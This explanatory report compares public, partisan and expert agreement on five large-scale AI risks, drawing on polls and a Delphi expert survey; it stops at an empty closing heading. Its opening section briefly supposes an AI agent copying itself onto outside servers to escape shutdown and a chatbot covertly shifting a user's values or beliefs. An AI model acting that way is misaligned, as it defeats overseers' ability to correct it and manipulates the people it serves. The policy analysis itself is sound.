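# Which AI risks could win broad agreement for action

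## What counts as broad consensus for action

People take some of the large-scale harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause more seriously than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as disruption of labour markets. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, lists 13 categories, from discrimination to warfare, and takes no position on how plausible or important any of them is. Governments cannot act on all these risks at once, and most actions they could take, such as passing a law, funding a defence or signing a treaty, need support from people who disagree about much else. The risks that could win that support may not be the worst ones.

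Five of them differ enough in who does the harm, and in what the harm consists of, to be worth comparing.

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) introduces it with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members released poison in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. An AI assistant could give a group with the same aim the biological knowledge its members lack.

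Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines it as systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) might copy itself onto outside servers before its operators can shut it down, and nobody could then find and delete all the copies.

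Concentration of power means AI giving a small group lasting economic, political or military power over everyone else. For example, a government might use AI to read every private message in the country, and so break up any opposition before it can organise.

Epistemic degradation means AI weakening people's ability, alone or together, to find out what is true. Value corruption means AI changing what people care about in ways they would reject if they could judge the change well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot leads them to believe the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, the harm is epistemic. If they know the facts and think the forest matters, but the conversation presses them, without their noticing, into putting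 economic needs first, their values have shifted while their beliefs stayed accurate. Sharma and colleagues add "or vice versa" in both cases, so a chatbot that talked a keen developer into conservation by the same means would do the same kind of harm.

The five risks overlap, which affects how to read the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues class propaganda, censorship and mass surveillance as malicious use, alongside bioterrorism, so a poll question about "bad people using AI" may capture worries about at least three of the risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes under loss of control a gradual process in which AI systems accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence. This closely resembles concentration of power, except that no human group ends up holding the power. A poll result reflects views on the danger described in the question,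 whatever label the pollster later gave it.

### Six things that agreement can mean

A risk has broad consensus for action when supporters of different parties, and the public and elites alike, agree that it is serious, that someone should do something about it, and roughly what. "Elites" covers AI experts, company heads, officials and legislators. News stories about polls tend to squeeze all this into one number, the share of people who say they are worried. At least six separate things are involved:

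1. how many people worry about the risk
2. how strongly they worry
3. how evenly the worry spreads across parties
4. how much salience the issue has, that is, how much weight people give it when they vote, spend or campaign
5. whether elites agree, both with the public and with one another
6. whether people agree on a remedy

A risk can do well on some of these and badly on others. The first two, for example, can differ even when the headline figure is the same. A figure of 70 percent worried might consist of 60 percent "somewhat" and 10 percent "very" worried, or the reverse. A pollster who adds the two answers together reports the same total for mild unease as for widespread alarm.

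The usual measure of how evenly agreement is spread across parties is the party gap, the percentage-point difference between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer. In countries with many parties, a small gap between two of them doesn't rule out disagreement among supporters of a third.

Salience is the component that the worry figure captures least. A person can truthfully say that AI-made pathogens frighten them and never choose a candidate on that basis. Salience also depends on what parties choose to stress. De Sio and Franklin (2012), in *Strategic Incentives, Issue Proximity and Party Support in Europe*, argue that parties gain most by stressing issues on which their own supporters agree and which also attract people outside the party. An issue that divides a party's supporters loses it votes, so its leaders will tend to keep quiet about it. Their tests on European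 data support this argument, since issues that met both conditions were better predictors of party support than the emphasis in the parties' manifestos. How much an AI risk matters at elections may therefore depend on whether some party expects to gain votes by talking about it.

Elite agreement has to be measured separately, since a poll of the public includes almost no AI researchers or legislators. Elite groups can also disagree with each other. Experts might agree that a danger is real while legislators split over it along party lines, and a company head might share the worry but oppose a law that would bind the company.

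That leaves the remedy, where agreement is most likely to come apart. Political science has a good account of why.

### Valence issues and position issues

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the American political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished valence issues from position issues. Valence issues are those on which voters all want the same thing, so parties compete over who can deliver it. On position issues, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower, people want different things and parties compete over what to do. Stokes was criticizing the standard mid-twentieth-century model of elections, in which voters and parties hold positions on a line from left to right and each voter chooses the nearest party. He argued that this model fitted poorly with how electorates respond to politics, and pointed out that voters do not spread along a line on valence issues.

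The same subject can involve both a valence issue and a position issue. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, give the economy as an example. Every voter prefers a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue. Whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting both is a position issue.

The same split appears in AI risks. Almost nobody wants a terrorist group to release an engineered virus, so catastrophic misuse, as a harm, is close to a pure valence issue. To address it, Hendrycks and colleagues propose better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous AI models, and legal liability for developers whose systems cause damage. Two people who fear the virus equally can disagree about every one of these measures because they disagree about courts, business regulation, or open science. The measures also have real downsides.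 Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a research team that openly releases an AI system with biological research abilities, which could speed up research and save lives but could also help someone build a weapon.

Sorting the five risks into the two types requires evidence. In a passage that De Sio and Franklin quote, Stokes wrote that the type of an issue is "a matter to be settled empirically and not on a priori logical grounds". De Sio and Franklin treat the two types as ends of a scale, with near-total agreement at one end and an even split at the other. The statement that income and wealth should go more towards ordinary people had 92 percent support in Slovenia, 75 percent in France and Italy, and 49 percent in Denmark. So it was close to a shared goal in Slovenia and a left-right dispute in Denmark. De Sio and Franklin suggest that from about 75 percent support upwards, an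 issue starts to work partly like a valence issue, with some parties competing to look credible on it instead of opposing it. This rule of thumb is useful for interpreting AI polls.

Some AI risks may not be valence issues, because people may disagree even about what counts as harm. Everyone wants to know the truth, but people who blame different sources for falsehoods will not necessarily recognise the same epistemic harm. If a chatbot persuades someone who loves a forest to support development, a neighbour who always favoured the development may think that person has finally come to the right view.

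De Sio and Franklin note that a policy could have drawbacks even if every voter in a country supported it, and that the issue behaves as a valence issue only as long as those drawbacks stay out of public debate. In January 2003, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68 percent did. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43 percent did, according to Pew's *Writing Survey Questions*. High support for an AI safety rule may also depend on the poll not mentioning the rule's drawbacks.

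### A worked example

Suppose a country has two parties with equal numbers of supporters, and a pollster asks everyone about two risks. These numbers are invented.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First party's supporters who are worried | 90% | 60% |
| Second party's supporters who are worried | 50% | 60% |
| Whole public | 70% | 60% |
| Party gap | 40 points | 0 points |

Risk B has broader agreement than risk A, even though A would be ten points ahead in a headline figure. A majority in each party worries about B, but the second party is evenly split over A. A legislator from that party who backs action on A can therefore expect half of the party's supporters not to share the concern. The headline figure hides this split because 90% and 50% average to 70%, just as 70% and 70% do.

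Risk A's total also depends on the sizes of the parties. If the first party grew to 60 percent of the public and worry within each party stayed the same, total worry about A would rise to 74 percent (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50). If that party shrank to 40 percent, the total would fall to 66 percent. The total for B would stay at 60 percent in both cases.

Risk B still falls short of consensus. Six in ten people in each party are worried about it, well below the 75 percent at which De Sio and Franklin see a shared goal begin to form. Risk A easily passes 75 percent in the first party but is an ordinary position issue in the second.

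A would probably get more attention. The first party's strategists can campaign on A because it unites their own side and appeals to half of the other, while B would fail to appeal to 40 percent of supporters whichever party took it up. The public may therefore hear far more about A, even though it agrees less about it. The table also doesn't show how strongly people feel, what elites think or which remedies people want. If nearly everyone worried about B were only "somewhat" worried, and the two parties wanted opposite laws, the even spread of concern across parties would matter little.

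### What a poll can establish

Pollsters question only a sample of the public, and another random sample would have given slightly different answers. If a share p of a simple random sample of n people give a particular answer, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and p near one half, that is about 3 percentage points either way.

Party figures are based on fewer people, so their margins of error are larger. With 400 supporters, the margin is about 5 points. For the gap between two parties with 400 supporters each, it is about 7 points, because both figures are uncertain. Risk A's gap of 40 points is far larger than that, but a gap of 5 points could be due to chance. Where the poll shows no gap, as with risk B, the true gap could still be several points in either direction. In practice, pollsters also weight their samples to match the population,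 which usually makes the margins somewhat wider.

The effects of question wording are harder to predict than sampling error and often larger. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked Americans which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those given a list of five issues, 58 percent picked the economy, compared with 35 percent of those who answered in their own words. Only 8 percent of the first group gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 43 percent of the second. So a list that includes AI can show how AI ranks against the other items, but it will tend to exaggerate how many people already had AI in mind. Open-ended questions are a better guide to salience, but Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* reports that many people skip them and that the answers vary widely in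 quality.

Poll results also depend on how broadly the pollster describes each item. In January 2002, a few months after the September 11 attacks, 34 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that President Bush should focus on foreign policy rather than domestic policy. When the alternative to domestic policy was "the war on terrorism", 52 percent chose it, although it was part of foreign policy. The same effect complicates any ranking of AI risks. A poll that compares "terrorists using AI to make a virus" with "AI affecting people's values" sets a vivid description against a vague one, and some of the difference in worry will come from the wording.

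Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In December 2008, 88 percent of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if the interviewer had just asked them about President Bush's performance, compared with 78 percent if the interviewer had not. A survey that opens with several questions about AI disasters could plausibly increase the worry it then measures.

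Many polls present a statement, such as "AI could threaten humanity", and ask whether people agree. This can overstate agreement, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and Pew Research Center reports that it is more common among people who are less educated or less informed. On AI, that could be a large part of the public, since few people have had reason to form a view on a risk such as value corruption before a pollster raises it. A better method is to offer two opposed statements and ask which comes closer to the person's own view, so that choosing the alarming statement means rejecting a reassuring one.

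## How the public ranks AI risks and where parties divide

The wording of a question can move the result by twenty points, so it is hard to compare one pollster's figure for hacking with another's for job loss. Asking the same people about several risks in the same format avoids much of this problem. The most useful recent survey to do this is a poll of 2,545 American adults that ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October 2026. Ipsos used a probability-based panel, whose members it picks at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. The pollsters asked about five things the growth of AI might lead to, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of respondents who see a "high risk" of each.

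| Outcome | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority | – |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority | – |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 points |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 points |
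| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 points |

For hacking and job loss, ABC News reports majorities in every party group without the exact figures.

"High risk" seems to combine two answers. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article that draws on the *Post*'s coverage, describes the job-loss figure as the share who see a high or very high risk. If so, the figures don't show how many people see a very high risk.

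The pollsters also put several questions to only half the sample. The method note in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH's reprint of the ABC story, gives half samples of 1,271 to 1,274 people but doesn't list the questions. The smaller samples matter most for the party gaps. If 30 percent of respondents identify with each party, a question put to everyone reaches about 760 Democrats and 760 Republicans, and the gap between them has a margin of error of about 5 points. A half-sample question reaches about 380 of each, which raises the margin to about 7 points. All three gaps in the table are larger than 7 points, so they are probably real, but the difference between a 13-point gap and a 16-point gap could easily be chance.

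### Ranking by the less worried party

Overall, four of the five outcomes each worry more than half the public. For a legislator who needs votes from both parties, the lower of the two party figures is more useful than the total. The Republican figure is the lower one for every outcome with exact figures. The lower figure is still above half for hacking, job loss and losing the ability to decide, but it is 36 percent for inequality.

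The bottom three risks rank in the same order among Republicans as among the whole public, but the gaps between them differ. Inequality trails losing the ability to decide by 8 points among the whole public and by 19 among Republicans, while its lead over extinction shrinks from 21 points to 12. The order of the top three among Republicans is less certain. The 73 percent total for hacking could reflect a Republican figure anywhere from the low fifties to the seventies, so hacking may or may not also rank first among Republicans.

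Ranking the risks by the size of the party gap gives yet another order. The gap is smaller for extinction than for inequality, partly because fewer people in either party see a high risk of extinction. In relative terms, extinction is nearly as divisive as inequality. Republicans are 60 percent as likely as Democrats to see a high risk of extinction, and 55 percent as likely to see a high risk of more inequality. The parties are closer on the risk of losing the ability to decide, where the figure is 81 percent.

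Some of each gap probably reflects how people feel about AI in general. In the same poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points. People who dislike AI will tend to rate most of its dangers as high, so a gap of about 16 points on any one danger isn't surprising. The gaps on extinction and on losing the ability to decide are about that size. The gap on inequality is almost twice as large, probably because inequality is also part of the older left-right dispute over sharing income.

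The evidence for this explanation is a December 2025 Fox News poll in which more than four in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents expected AI to widen the income gap. Republicans can expect a wider gap without considering it a danger. Opinion may also have shifted in the ten months between the polls. Either way, asking about inequality, the economic issue closest to concentration of power, will make concentration of power look more partisan than other wordings might.

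The Republican figures also combine groups with different views. About six in ten Republicans in the ABC poll identified with MAGA, President Trump's movement. Of these, 80 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. Even so, 54 percent of all Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 80 percent of Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports nearly the same result from a separate survey, with 58 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats. More Republicans want extra regulation than call AI bad for society, so some Republicans support regulation without holding that view. These results don't show which specific rules people would support, though.

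### Goals that the parties share

Another way to find common ground is to ask what the government should try to achieve. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about this from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave these answers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

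Both goals therefore pass the 75 percent mark, above which De Sio and Franklin think an issue starts to work like a valence issue. They also seem to pass it, or come very close, within each party. Promoting technological innovation also drew similar shares from the two parties, but only about half of adults rated it highly, so it resembles risk B in the invented example.

The parties disagree about what else the government should pursue. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, which carries the Associated Press story on the poll, reports that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Similarly, in the ABC poll, 41 percent of Republicans and 25 percent of Democrats saw a big chance that AI would lead to American dominance in the technology. A rule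 that slowed American companies would therefore conflict with something many Republicans value, even if they feared the same danger as Democrats. The AP-NORC figures on speed fit this reading, since 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

The near-unanimity on human control needs some discounting. The question named a goal that almost nobody opposes and attached no price to it. Compare three ways in which pollsters approached roughly the same danger in 2026:

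| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| Concerned about humans losing control of powerful AI (Narrative Strategies, June) | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| Highly important to keep AI under human control (AP-NORC, September) | about 80% | similar | similar |

The middle row comes from a poll of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies, a communications firm. The three questions cover slightly different things, because people could lose control of AI without dying out. They also call for different kinds of judgement, since a person who thinks extinction is unlikely can still want the government to prevent it. The 33 percent and the 80 percent are therefore compatible, and neither is the "true" level of concern, though an advocate and an opponent of new rules could each quote one of them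 accurately.

### How far the party gap depends on the question

Narrative Strategies let voters tick every concern that applied to them. The results contain almost no partisan division.

| Concern | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation, scams or fake content | 59% | 61% | 58% |
| Privacy and use of personal data | 50% | 54% | 48% |
| Job losses or changes in how people make a living | 48% | 50% | 47% |
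| Children and teenagers using AI in unsafe or unhealthy ways | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Humans losing control of powerful AI systems | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| Bias, errors or unfair treatment | 34% | 35% | 34% |

The survey sampled about 457 voters from each party, so the margin of error on a gap between the parties is roughly 6.5 points, and none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. Losing control is the only risk that more Republicans than Democrats selected. Only 4 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans said they were not especially concerned about AI.

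The parties differ more when surveys ask how serious the risks are. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A tick list would miss this gap if both parties had the same concerns but Democrats held them more strongly, because a tick records only that a concern exists.

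The parties may also have moved apart over the summer, between the June tick list and the autumn polls. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned from 2021 until June 2025, when the two drew level at 50 and 51 percent. By autumn 2026 Democrats were much more worried on several measures. In between, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", which may have led some of his supporters to play the risks down.

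Timing seems to explain only part of the contrast. Annenberg finished its interviews by 19 July and found a 22-point gap on regulation, at about the same time as Narrative Strategies found hardly any gap on concerns. The kind of question therefore also matters a good deal. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers conclude from a national survey that AI is not a polarised issue, although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Democrats and Republicans seem closest on what worries them, and further apart on how serious those risks are and whether the government has done enough.

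Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the ABC poll, 26 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 49 percent trusted neither. In April the two parties had been roughly level. AP-NORC's September figures were 23, 21 and 39 percent. If parties stress the issues on which voters find them credible, both have only a weak reason to campaign on AI risk, though whichever party earns that trust first could gain an advantage.

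### What the lists leave out

Job loss shows how much a risk's rank depends on the other risks in the poll. The AI company Anthropic ran the Public Record survey among about 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Job loss came first at 64 percent, ahead of cognitive dependency at 56 and misinformation at 52, according to press reports. It came second to hacking in the ABC poll, and third behind misinformation and privacy on the Narrative Strategies list. It also trailed AI-driven political chaos by 71 percent to 77 in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), and harm to privacy by 56 to 63 in the poll described in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026).

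Job loss is near the top of all these lists, but it usually loses first place when a pollster also offers hacking, privacy or political disorder. Anthropic's huge sample cuts the sampling error to about half a point, but it can't be used to tell how people would have rated a risk that was missing from the list. Anthropic also sells AI systems and has a stake in which dangers the public discusses, which is a reason to want a pollster without that interest to ask the same questions.

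The outcome that people fear most from AI may not be the one that affects how they vote. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job loss. Support for a new data centre nearby fell from 37 percent to 23 percent if the centre would add five dollars to the monthly energy bill. Data centres have since become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, and iDNES.cz mentions the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates in those states have distanced themselves from the Trump administration's support for data centres. ABC News found that 81 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community. None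 of the five large-scale risks is tied to a comparable household bill or local building.

The five risks also don't match the lists neatly. "AI hacking secure computer systems" could mean criminals using AI (misuse) or AI systems acting on their own (loss of control). Extinction is an outcome that several of the risks could lead to. Losing the ability to make decisions without AI is close to epistemic degradation, since people who cannot reason without a chatbot cannot easily check what it tells them. It may also overlap with value corruption, depending on whether respondents imagined losing the skill to decide or losing their own sense of what they want. This item has broad support across parties, and the similar "cognitive dependency" item did well in Anthropic's survey, so the worry does not seem limited to one questionnaire.

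None of these lists includes biological weapons, the risk that AI could give a small group lasting political power, or the risk that it could change what people care about. The closest result on power is from a CBS News (2026) poll, in which 78 percent said that AI companies want to give themselves more power. A person could believe that about the companies' motives and still expect them to fail. The closest result on changed values is from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which two-thirds of respondents worried about people giving up human relationships for AI companions. Someone might worry about that because companions are addictive or because lonely people suffer, without having any view about values.

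Pollsters have not asked about political concentration of power or value corruption, so we don't know how the public ranks these risks or whether the parties divide over them. This gap doesn't show that the public is indifferent. It also isn't evidence of a hidden consensus, since adding an item to a list raises the number of people who choose it. There is good evidence of division over inequality.

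Letting people name risks in their own words could help fill this gap. Interviews in news stories about polls hint at what they might say. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and then brought up the film *The Terminator*. Another interviewee worried that AI "can create a lack of personal connections" and makes people lazy because they no longer research things for themselves. A woman in Missouri told the *Washington Post*, according to iDNES.cz, that she had taken some AI-made videos for real and did not want her children to use AI in place of human contact. Reporters pick such people for their stories, so their answers don't show how common these concerns are. But two of the three raised human connection, which is on neither the ABC list nor the Narrative Strategies list, and two raised problems with finding out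 what is true.

### Is concern still growing?

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. It was 52 percent again in Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

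Other measures have moved more. Pew found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. Pew's middle option may explain some of the difference, because the 37 percent who feel equally concerned and excited could become much more pessimistic about jobs, or about their own lives, and still give Pew the same answer.

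The age gap in concern has also narrowed while the total held steady. In 2021, 31 percent of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, compared with 43 percent of those aged 65 and over. By 2026 the figures were 55 and 59 percent. Nearly all the increase among people over 30 came in the first two years, while concern among those under 30 kept rising. Gallup also found that views of AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs cooled most among young adults. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over, so older people's unease with new technology can no longer explain worry about AI.

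### Beyond the United States

All the party gaps above are American, and there is no strong reason to expect the same ones elsewhere. The United States has two large parties, a president who openly takes a side on AI, and a contest with China that matters more to Republicans than to Democrats. The size of the gap on inequality may be especially specific to the United States. De Sio and Franklin found that European countries differ widely on sharing income and wealth, so AI-driven inequality could plausibly be a shared concern in one country and a partisan one in another.

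In one large international survey, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The survey covered 21 countries, including Germany, France, Poland, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil. The sponsor is again an AI company, and online interviews leave out many adults in countries such as India.

A survey of about 1,000 people per country can compare national averages fairly well, but it compares parties much less reliably. In a country where two parties each have the support of a fifth of adults, it would reach about 200 supporters of each, and the margin of error on the gap between them would be nearly 10 points. A 13-point gap, like the American one on losing the ability to decide, would barely stand out from chance, and a gap half that size would not stand out at all. Measuring whether AI risks unite or divide parties in Europe or Asia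 would require national samples several times larger, with the same list of risks in every country.

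## Where experts and leaders agree and where they scatter

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025 about how bad 24 risks could become by 2030. Most earlier expert surveys asked about AI as a whole, so they could not show how experts rank individual risks.

The researchers used the Delphi method, which pools expert judgement over several anonymous rounds. In the first round, the experts gave ratings and could add their reasons. Before each of the next two rounds, they saw the panel's answers and reasons, without names, and could revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group. Sharing reasons should also clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently, so those that remain are more likely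 to be real. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks only roughly match the five compared here, and none corresponds to value corruption. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is close to catastrophic misuse. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" is close to concentration of power but also includes inequality. Epistemic degradation is spread over at least three categories: false information that AI systems produce by accident, deliberate disinformation, and a "loss of consensus reality" in which people end up in separate bubbles. Loss of control falls mostly under misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and partly under "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception and self-copying that could cause mass harm whether or not anyone intends it.

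### How severe the experts think each risk is

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm to civilisation such as the global collapse of democracy. This threshold is lower than the word suggests, because a wave of cybercrime that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would meet it. The researchers first set the damage threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

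| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The five severity scores differ by only 0.05, so we can learn almost nothing from their order. The chances of catastrophe differ more, because very different expectations can produce the same mean. An expert who splits the points evenly between levels 3 and 4 gives a mean of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe. Another who puts 25 points on each of the top four levels gives the same mean and a 25 percent chance. The panel apparently saw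 false information as a more certain but less extreme harm than dangerous capabilities.

Misalignment had an estimated 17 percent or so chance of causing a catastrophe, which pragmatic measures would cut to 9 percent. Without further action, power centralization was about as likely to cause one. Pragmatic measures would reduce that risk somewhat less, leaving it above 10 percent. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are also well placed to capture its benefits.

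The panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These figures are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than generalist forecasters with good track records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for much worse catastrophes, including ones that kill 800 million people. The two sets of estimates therefore don't directly contradict each other, though the gap is a reason to be cautious about the 10 percent figure.

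The averages also hide disagreement. Experts broadly expected "substantial" harm from most risks but differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, especially from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. Agreement is probably easier on cybercrime because experts can base their estimates on past cases, which don't exist for those three risks.

The experts agreed far more about who should act, coming close to consensus on that and on the need for action. For nearly all the risks, the typical expert rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5 out of 5. The panel rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable and among the least responsible.

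MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, presents stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination as implications the experts point to. These are reasonable inferences, but the researchers did not ask the experts which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt.

### Three choices out of 24

In a separate question, the researchers showed every expert all 24 risks and asked for the three that worried them most over the next five years.

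| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Each expert could choose three of 24 risks, so all of them could have chosen weapons and cyberattacks, the leading risk, but nearly three-quarters did not. If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk, so the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Saeri and colleagues call this dispersion, which seems right, because AI experts do not have a shared top priority.

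Experts may still be concerned about the risks they left out, since a risk that every expert ranked fourth would score zero. The 26.8 percent here also isn't comparable to the 73 percent of Americans who saw a high risk of AI hacking in the October ABC poll, because respondents to that poll could call every danger high.

The scores also depend on how finely the list divides each danger. Two of the top five are forms of epistemic degradation, and the share of experts who put at least one of them in their top three could range from about 22 percent, if the same experts chose both, to almost 44 percent, if no expert chose both. Combining weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities would give a range of 27 to 48 percent. A list with fewer, broader categories might therefore have produced a clear winner, though it isn't obvious which risk that would have been.

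Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity, possibly because the severity scale covered deaths, money, rights, privacy and democratic norms but not a person's independence or character. Value corruption will also tend to score too low on such a scale, even if experts worry about it.

Because of how the researchers recruited the panel, the study is good evidence about people who study AI risk but weak evidence about company heads and officials. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job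 or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 79 percent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced systems), and twelve worked in government.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the United States many of the same questions. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences, and published the comparison in April 2025.

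| | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Worried that government regulation won't go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |

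The two groups disagreed widely about AI's overall effect but had similar views on false information and regulation. Only 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, so most of the experts who feared weak regulation were not pessimists. A legislator who wants tighter rules can expect a similar share of each group to support them, without first settling whether AI will do more good than harm.

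Jobs may still be the issue that most divides experts and the public, though the newer evidence is thin and concerns economists rather than AI researchers. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which reposts a story from the newsletter Platformer, describes a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Most of the public expects fewer jobs. Job loss and inequality therefore fall short of broad consensus for different reasons. On job loss, the parties agree but the public and the experts do not.

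Pew's experts also seem much more optimistic than the Delphi panel. The two studies asked different questions, but they also recruited different people. Pew looked for people who work on AI, while Saeri and colleagues looked for people who work on its risks. Any claim that "experts agree" about AI therefore needs to specify which experts.

### Which risks the joint statements mention

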